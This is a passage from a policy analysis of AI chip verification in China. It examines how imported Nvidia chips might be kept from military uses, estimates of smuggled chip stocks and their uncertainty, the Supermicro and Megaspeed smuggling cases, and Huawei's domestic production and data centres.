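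Bloomberg Law's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (January 2026) describes a sharper division. Citing people familiar with the plan, it reports that China would let companies buy H200s for some commercial uses but would bar the chips from the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises because of security concerns. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither quotes a published rule. But they agree with each other and with the regulator's public complaint, and they describe the division one would expect if the imported chips were verified.

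### Chinese rules that protect domestic chipmakers

Other restrictions can be mistaken for segregation. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). The guidance depends on a project's funding rather than on how sensitive its work is. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so it could apply to an online shop's servers as easily as to a police database. Reuters' sources weren't sure whether it applied nationwide.

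*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of a plan that Chinese officials were drafting in June 2026. The plan calls for a national network of data centres, mostly run by the state companies China Mobile and China Telecom, in which local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology. This is industrial policy, but it could affect verification because it would put a large share of the country's unverified compute in the hands of companies that take orders from the state. The state could then order them to move that capacity to military work without having to buy anything.

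The H200 approvals of July and August 2026 were also mainly a matter of industrial policy. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could buy limited numbers if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be less than 200,000. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that applicants also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) added that US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

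Many of the H200s seem to have stopped in Hong Kong. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that very few had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By early November, about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and Beijing had not approved larger imports.

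An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the H200s stored in Hong Kong amount to about 600,000 H100e, slightly more than the imports in the displacement example. While they remain in storage, they do not displace any domestic chips. If Beijing released them, the effect on military computing would depend on how much commercial demand was still unmet and whether the government let companies keep the domestic chips they already had.

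The motives behind these limits are mixed. The Straits Times lists the wish to develop a domestic chip industry and fear of cybersecurity risks among the reasons for the delay. The approval criteria are more informative than the stated motives. Officials asked why the buyer needed an American chip, which is what they would ask to protect Huawei's sales. If they wanted to keep secrets off foreign hardware, they would have needed to ask what data the chip would process and for whom.

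### What military buyers have purchased

However, procurement records show parts of China's military and its suppliers seeking American chips. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese firms. Nvidia's A100, H100 and other restricted chips continued to appear in People's Liberation Army (PLA) records after successive rounds of US controls. The buyers included operational units and cyber-warfare organisations, and they increasingly used intermediaries, shell companies and rented computing.

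Universities are another route. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The investigation's fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (C4ADS, 2026), lists some buyers' stated purposes. A state telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a "communications management platform". Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a design institute owned by a state shipbuilder that does defence work, sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely.

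Those stated purposes are civilian, and a university with defence ties also teaches and does ordinary research. The case is stronger for two universities known for military research. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025. Beihang University, which does aerospace and defence research, bought a workstation with four in March 2026. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partner companies had won bids since 2022 to supply institutions that the United States had blacklisted for military ties, although the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

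These purchases are good evidence against a division in which the army uses Chinese chips and companies use American ones, but much weaker evidence against the division that matters to an inspector, in which sensitive work runs on unverified chips and other work on verified ones. The A100s in Harbin have no mandated verification, so a military job on them is already on unverified compute. A PLA unit that buys a smuggled A100 might still refuse a new chip that reports its location to a foreign server. Most of the known purchases also involve older models, while the reported ban of January 2026 concerned the H200. However, the OECD's *Chinese Military-Affiliated Institutions Seek Advanced Nvidia AI Chips Despite Export Controls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions military and defence-linked universities that tried to buy or rent H200s. If China's ban is real, some of the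 institutions it is meant to restrain have apparently tried to get round it.

Costello also found that American processors were frequently disguised in the records inside "domestic" Chinese servers. Neither an inspector nor a Chinese official trying to enforce a domestic-only rule can assume that a Chinese-branded server contains Chinese chips.

The size of the PLA's orders also helps predict which work will move to unverified chips. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. Those studied for the paper covered uses such as finding ships, supporting commanders' decisions and detecting intruders on networks. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The collection leaves out classified projects, which may be much larger. Still, if much military AI consists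 of jobs of this size, the PLA could run it on a small fraction of the country's unverified compute. The paper also found requests to use models that DeepSeek and others had trained on American hardware, so the PLA can benefit from imported chips without running anything on them.

### Why leading developers may keep training on imports

Training the most capable models is the hardest work to move to domestic chips. Domestic chips are slower, and developers have spent years writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Free Malaysia Today notes that developers used to Nvidia's software have been reluctant to switch. Wang and Delach cite a report in *Securities Times*, a Chinese financial newspaper, that chips like the H100 and H200 are still favoured for heavy training.

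Beijing's approvals followed the same preference. Analysts told Feng that the July decision was probably meant to relieve a temporary bottleneck in training leading models. AsiaOne reported that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. If the H200s had been verified, China would have been doing its most advanced training on verified chips and its routine work on unverified ones, the reverse of what an evader would do.

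No agreement currently forbids this training, however, so a Chinese developer risks little by doing it on an American chip. The approvals therefore show how strongly developers prefer Nvidia when exposure would do them little harm, but not what they would do if a workload check might reveal a forbidden run. A state facing such checks might accept a much slower run on domestic chips, or might decide that the run wasn't worth doing. The second outcome would be a success for partial verification, since the agreement would have stopped a violation by making it harder to carry out.

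A shortage of computing power limits both segregation and displacement. The Straits Times describes Chinese laboratories struggling to get enough of it, and Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500. The price of H200 servers has tripled, another sign of unmet demand. China in late 2026 therefore looks more like the lower rows of the displacement table than the top row, and a modest shipment of verified chips would probably free few domestic ones.

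A shortage also makes military and commercial users compete for the same hardware. Costello concluded that US controls had caused the PLA friction and shortages but had not cut off its access. An army that can't get enough domestic chips may take any chips it can find, including imported ones that its security officials dislike. But a government can allocate chips by decree, and it would likely give priority to the small, secret jobs it values most, leaving companies to bear most of the shortage.

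### India's reactors as a precedent for displacement

The closest precedent is the nuclear deal between the United States and India. In a separation plan of March 2006, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under IAEA safeguards. It kept the other eight outside safeguards, along with its fast-breeder programme and the reactors that made plutonium for weapons. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to let India buy foreign uranium for the safeguarded reactors. The safeguards were meant to keep that uranium from being used in bombs.

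Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana argued in *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (2006) that the US-India nuclear deal would help India's weapons programme even if India used imported uranium only in safeguarded reactors. They estimated that India mined about 300 tonnes of uranium a year, while its unsafeguarded reactors and weapons programme together needed about 475, so it was running down its stocks. Eight of the 14 reactors were newly coming under safeguards and had been burning domestic uranium. Once they switched to imported fuel, India could use its own uranium elsewhere. If it ran unsafeguarded power reactors to suit weapons production, it could make up to 200 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. K. Subrahmanyam, an influential Indian strategist, had publicly recommended in 2005 that India classify as many reactors as possible as civilian and save its own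 uranium for weapons.

Ashley Tellis, who had advised the American side in the negotiations, replied in *Atoms for War?* (2006) that India did not need imports to build a bigger arsenal. Tellis put the country's uranium reserves at 78,000 tonnes. Even if India used a quarter of the cores of its eight unsafeguarded power reactors to make weapons material, those reactors and its weapons reactors would need at most about 30,000 tonnes over the rest of their lives. Tellis thought the shortage was real but temporary, caused by too little mining and milling capacity. India was also making much less weapons plutonium than it could, which suggested that political choice limited the arsenal more than uranium supply did.

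The two arguments are partly about different periods. Tellis is more convincing about how large an arsenal India could eventually build, while Mian and colleagues are more convincing about the years before new mines opened, when each tonne of imported fuel relieved a shortage. India's arsenal has since grown slowly, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated it at about 180 warheads in January 2025. This slow growth fits Tellis's account of Indian restraint, but it can't show where the freed uranium went, because international inspectors have no access to the eight reactors outside safeguards.

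For chips, the dispute depends on whether a shortage of unverified compute limits the sensitive work. It probably doesn't for most of the military projects in the PLA's public requests. A state with 800,000 H100e of domestic chips could run thousands of jobs on the scale of the Harbin server without importing any, so Tellis's reasoning applies and verified imports would add little. Training a leading model takes a far larger share of a country's chips, and Chinese developers say computing power is what they lack. Mian and colleagues' argument is stronger for that work, at least until domestic production catches up.

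Chips differ from uranium in two ways that affect the size of the problem. A freed chip can do sensitive work for years, whereas freed uranium can serve a weapons programme only once because a reactor uses up its fuel. But chips are less interchangeable than natural uranium. A domestic chip that has been answering chatbot queries may be a poor substitute for an H200 in a large training run.

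## Estimating how many smuggled chips a country holds

Smuggled chips are especially hard to count because the people who handle them have good reason to keep quiet. An estimate has to start from what is public and allow for what isn't. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power, gives the most detailed estimate for China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of the computing power in China. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

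The study estimates the number of smuggled chips in China in two ways. The first is based on diversion, when chips leave the legal supply chain outside China, and the second on resale, when they reach a user inside China. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should be roughly equal.

### Counting from alleged cases

The diversion method starts with a list of 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. They range from a college student with six A100s to schemes worth billions of dollars, and add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

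Two cases make up nine-tenths of that total. The larger, at about 141,000 H100e, involves people associated with the American server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other, at about 111,000 H100e, involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The Megaspeed figure is based on missing chips. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, but they could also be in a warehouse or a data centre that Nvidia didn't see.

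Epoch AI then makes two corrections, one that lowers the estimate and one that raises it. The first allows for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China. The model counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also applies a general discount of about 20% to the reported amounts.

The second correction accounts for unreported smuggling. It depends on the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that show up in a public case, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud have found detection rates of 25% and 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching repeat offenders can also expose their earlier shipments. The study's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but one of its notes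 puts the upper end at 60%.

With both corrections, the diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### How much depends on the detection rate

The interval is so wide because the estimate depends on the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that appear in public cases. If that rate is a quarter, the true total is four times the number in those cases. The table shows this calculation for three detection rates, first with the full alleged total and then with a discounted one.

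| Detection rate | Total implied by 282,000 H100e alleged | Total implied by 153,000 H100e after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The discounted figure of 153,000 is a rough stand-in for the study's first correction. It is 80% of the sum of three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all of the smaller cases.

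The full simulation draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to see how the totals spread out. Detection rates near 10% or 80% come up less often than rates near 25%, and a low detection rate may be drawn together with a heavy discount on the allegations. Even so, the right-hand column comes close to the study's own diversion result, which suggests most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate.

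In the right-hand column, lowering the detection rate from 25% to 10% adds 920,000 H100e to the estimate, while raising it to 80% removes only 420,000. For an inspector who needs an upper limit on unverified compute, overestimating the detection rate is therefore a greater risk than underestimating it.

The detection rate has to be the share of smuggled chips detected, not the share of schemes. Suppose one scheme moves 90,000 chips and nine others move 1,000 each. Investigators who catch only the largest have detected 10% of the schemes but 91% of the chips. If large schemes are easier to notice, using the share of schemes detected would make the estimated total too high.

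### Counting from sellers in China

The resale method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. Reporters can find some sellers because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and the sellers want customers. In July 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them.

Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024. For 2025 it uses a wider range, 20 to 200, because fewer reports that year gave the number of sellers. It assumes each seller moves between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The model allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when US restrictions had blocked sales of the H20 and one company reportedly sold almost $400 million of smuggled hardware.

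These ranges produce very different totals. If 75 sellers each move 2,000 chips a year, the annual total is 150,000. It is 20,000 with 40 sellers moving 500 chips each, and 750,000 with 150 sellers moving 5,000 each.

The estimated range also depends on whether sellers' volumes rise and fall together. Epoch AI gives all sellers a shared market factor and lets each vary around it. Drawing a single average volume for all of them would make the range unrealistically wide, because one high draw would raise everyone's sales. If the model instead drew each seller's volume separately, high and low draws would mostly cancel out and the range would be too narrow.

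Some users arrange their own imports instead of buying from these sellers. The study assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers, so 150,000 chips sold would mean about 183,000 smuggled in total. It then converts this total to H100e using the mix of chip models, because some are much faster than others. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip common in the 2025 cases, has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100.

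The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two results

Epoch AI combines the methods by averaging draws from both, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is still 660,000, closer to the other method's 700,000 than to diversion's 530,000. Both distributions have long upper tails, so a very high draw from one method keeps the average high even when the other draw is moderate. The combined median is therefore partly a product of the averaging, and the difference between 530,000 and 660,000 shouldn't carry much weight.

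Averaging also narrows the range. The top of the combined range is about 5.5 times the bottom, compared with 9 times for diversion and 10 times for resale. That precision is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but the methods share some evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in 2025 came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

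The median is reasonable for a best guess about China's computing power. But an inspector making a country-wide claim needs an upper limit, and should start from 1.6 million. Under the model, there is still a 5% chance that the true number is higher.

### Why similar estimates are weak confirmation

Two earlier estimates were lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

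*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the count through 2025. It used CNAS's estimate of 140,000 for 2024 and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from its own simulation.

| Estimate (median) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e, from CNAS | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e |
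| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 663,000 H100e |

The annual medians in the last row don't add up to the total, because medians of skewed distributions generally don't.

Part of the difference comes from assumptions about chip models. ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e because it assumes smugglers mostly chose H100s and H200s. Epoch AI reads the CNAS model as including many older A100s and converts its estimate to 103,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does, which raises its H100e total more than its chip count.

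The later estimates build on the first, so the agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 comes from CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale method uses CNAS's range for the number of sellers. The estimates also rely on many of the same news reports. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. A mistake about that case would therefore affect both of the newer estimates.

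Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on CNAS's count of sellers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e. Mismatches in trade statistics can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country, and this comparison covers only one route. Still, the gap makes a total in the low tens of thousands hard to believe.

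### Nvidia's denial

For a long time, Nvidia disputed that there were any smuggled chips to count. Jensen Huang's denial in May 2025 conflicted with every estimate above. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) describes a different tone before House lawmakers on 1 December 2026, when Huang mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know". Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that he admitted some chips had ended up in China but maintained that Nvidia hadn't known.

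Since Huang's admission to the Senate two days later, Nvidia has denied only that it knew of any diversion. In prepared testimony, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and said the same about Megaspeed. But Mollman reports that Huang also told senators Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections gave the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

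This testimony establishes that smuggling happens, but not how many chips are smuggled. A seller's belief about its customers is also weak evidence of where the chips went, especially when the seller earns money from the sales.

### Where the two largest cases stand

Because the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases dominate the diversion method, their outcomes could change the estimate. Neither is a case against Nvidia.

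In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people in the Supermicro case: Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

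In August, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, who are accused of helping to forge documents for illegal server exports (Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica).

Sun's plea makes it much harder to deny that the scheme existed, but it doesn't settle how large the scheme was. Epoch AI points out that the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers as having reached China, although it also says that most of the servers ordered went there. At the same value per H100e, $510 million is about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the amount in the study's list of cases. The trial may narrow that range.

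The indictment is also relevant to the detection rate, because prosecutors say Sun misled a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were in fact already in China. If an in-person inspection can fail to detect smuggling, finding nothing at other companies is weak evidence that they still have their chips.

The Megaspeed case is at an earlier stage. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments confirmed the investigation in November 2026, in a statement that referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred" and announced no charges. Later that month, the United States put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell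 them (Shilov, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, 2026).

Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Because a company under investigation is paying for the census, outsiders would need to check it against serial numbers and the chips themselves. The census is still relevant because the estimate depends on where the chips are. If all 50,000 missing chips turned up outside China, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. If investigators traced them all to China, Epoch AI's discount for this case would be too large.

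### What the total leaves out

The estimate gives little information about who has the chips. The diversion method tracks chips leaving the legal supply chain, and the resale method counts sellers, so neither identifies the final users. The purchase records that C4ADS found cover only 56 chips. An inspector can't tell from the total number of chips whether an army, a leading AI developer or hundreds of small companies hold most of them.

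The estimate also counts chips that arrived without subtracting those that have since failed. ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out chips either, and notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips. It is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. If 5% failed for good each year, 660,000 H100e would shrink to about 566,000 after three years. That loss is small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips arrived, so failures would matter much only if they were far more common.

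Less is known about whether the chips sit in clusters large enough for training. A developer can't easily use 10,000 chips for one large training run if 100 owners hold 100 each. Some evidence suggests that the chips are scattered. Sellers told reporters about monthly sales of a few dozen chips and orders of 200 or 300. But the same reporting includes single orders of 2,000 and 2,400, and most of the alleged volume comes from two very large cases. Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres, an average of about 3,200 per site, but nobody has shown that the firms obtained the chips. A cautious upper limit should still count scattered chips in full.

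### Smuggling since the end of 2025

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) comes closest. It estimated in November that smuggled chips and chips rented through remote access together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, so the two are not independent.

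Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI suggested in April that the disruption of several large smuggling operations might reduce the flow of chips. H200 server prices in China have tripled, which could mean that fewer chips are getting through or that more buyers want them. Governments also keep finding new cases. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported in November that Malaysia was investigating a Megaspeed subsidiary and that Singapore had charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers. If each server held eight AI chips, they would contain about 7,300, though the authorities have not said that all of them went to China.

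Imports by suspected intermediaries are also poor evidence of how many chips reach China. Drawing on Bloomberg's findings, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the point in 2025 when Nvidia says it cut the company off. Some of these chips may already be among the 136,000 in Epoch AI's calculation, and those still in Megaspeed's data centres shouldn't be counted as China's.

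Until someone publishes a better figure, an inspector can only extrapolate. If smuggling in 2026 matched Epoch AI's median for 2025, it would add about 480,000 H100e and bring the total to roughly 1.1 million by the end of the year. If the flow halved, the total would be about 900,000. Both totals are well within the study's range for the end of 2025.

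## Estimating domestic chip output and the share of compute covered

China's own factories have probably supplied more of its unverified compute than smugglers have. Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, measured by the chips' rated speed. Domestic chips are also easier to count than smuggled ones, because Chinese chipmakers publish sales figures and their factories depend on equipment and materials that analysts can track. Huawei publishes little data, so analysts estimate how many chips it could make from the available parts.

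### From wafers to finished chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory that supplies them with data. Leading chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which makers stack memory dies on top of one another and place the stacks beside the logic. Whichever part runs out first limits output:

chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (good memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip).

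Yield is the share of parts that work. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If *D* is the number of defects per unit of area, a die of area *A* works with a probability of about

e^(−*DA*).

Epoch AI's September 2026 report on Huawei uses the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of such chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies made the same way would. The same formula gives a yield of 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres and 35% for one of 400. The logic dies in Huawei's leading AI chips of 2025 and 2026 are roughly these two sizes, and Huawei probably shrank them to improve the yield.

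Suppose a factory uses 10,000 wafers a month to make the smaller dies. Each wafer holds about 140 dies, of which 49 work. With two dies per chip and a fifth of chips lost in packaging, the factory would make about 2.4 million chips a year. The assumed yields are only illustrative, but 10,000 wafers a month is a modest share of forecast capacity. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively forecast that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026.

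### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s (880,000 H100e). Nvidia's output for the year is about 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's by computing power, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Almost all of Huawei's output should stay in China. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling the chips abroad.

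The estimate comes from adding up the memory available for each model. The last column below shows the chips in H100e, counting each Ascend 950 as about 0.5 and each 910C as about 0.8.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory other than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
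| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The total is more certain than the individual rows. It matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, but Epoch AI calls the precise mix uncertain and its figure for smuggled memory highly speculative. Epoch AI estimated that figure by converting unusually high revenue at two distributors into memory at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

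### Why memory is the limit

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Half use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Huawei mostly can't replace. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The 910Cs that use this stockpile are 29% of the year's chips but provide nearly 40% of the computing power, because the 910C is an older model with larger logic dies.

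Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will expand its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Most of that growth comes too late for chips made in 2026, because it takes about five months to get from the first wafer to a finished chip. Accounting for the gradual expansion and this delay cuts the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters. Anyone checking the estimate therefore needs to know when CXMT's new lines started as well as how large they are.

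Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. A much rougher calculation with optimistic assumptions gives 12 to 18 million in 2030. A stock of verified imports that looked substantial in 2026 could by then be a small fraction of one year's domestic production.

### More optimistic and more pessimistic estimates

Patel and colleagues were far more optimistic about logic die production. In September 2025 they calculated that SMIC and Huawei could make enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but they expected a memory shortage to keep output lower. They thought CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million chips without more foreign supplies.

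Output has apparently turned out higher, mainly because Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM. Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Epoch AI agrees that slower memory restricts the chip's uses. The 950PR is meant for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's prompt, because writing the answer needs faster memory.

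The 5 million figure is still useful to an inspector because it indicates how much production better access to memory could allow. At the 910C's rating, it would be about 4 million H100e in one year. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM and on the tools for making it. It did not ask for lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, or for more access to TSMC, Taiwan's leading contract chipmaker. A deal that relaxed the HBM controls in return for verification features on imported chips could add more unverified compute than verified compute.

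The lowest recent estimate, from the Institute for Progress and cited by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, a Blackwell model. It may be lower than other estimates partly because it counts in B300s rather than Huawei's own chips. A B300 is nearly seven times as fast as an Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, so the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would equal about 160,000 B300s.

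None of these figures include China's other chipmakers. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute in 2025 includes their sales to date, but some of its figures stop at mid-year.

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| Alibaba's T-Head | 470,000 | 71,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 37,000 |
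| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,000 |

The other makers had sold almost as many chips as Huawei, but with less than a third of the computing power. Figures for their 2026 output are harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic AI compute. If that is still true, the others would add roughly 220,000 H100e this year.

### Checking the chips from space

Production models don't measure whether anyone has installed the chips and switched them on. To investigate this, Epoch AI studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. It used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then divided by the power each chip needs. According to its directory entry *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI judged which buildings were working by looking for blurred fan blades,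 water vapour above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside.

Huawei's Horinger data centre had about 19,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) in June 2025 and 81,000 by August 2026, when it drew 170 megawatts. Epoch AI projects 141,000 in early 2028. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the site's current capacity at about 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The 81,000 estimate assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, a rate reported for the wider district and not for Huawei's buildings. If every rack were full, the estimate would be about 107,000.

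A second site in Inner Mongolia is larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it holds 123,000 H100e of Ascend chips, possibly for ByteDance. Together, the two sites hold about 204,000 H100e, or 29% of Huawei's output through 2025 by ChinaTalk's count. This is good evidence that large Huawei clusters are running, but most of the chips must be elsewhere, and two sites aren't enough to confirm the national total.

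### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

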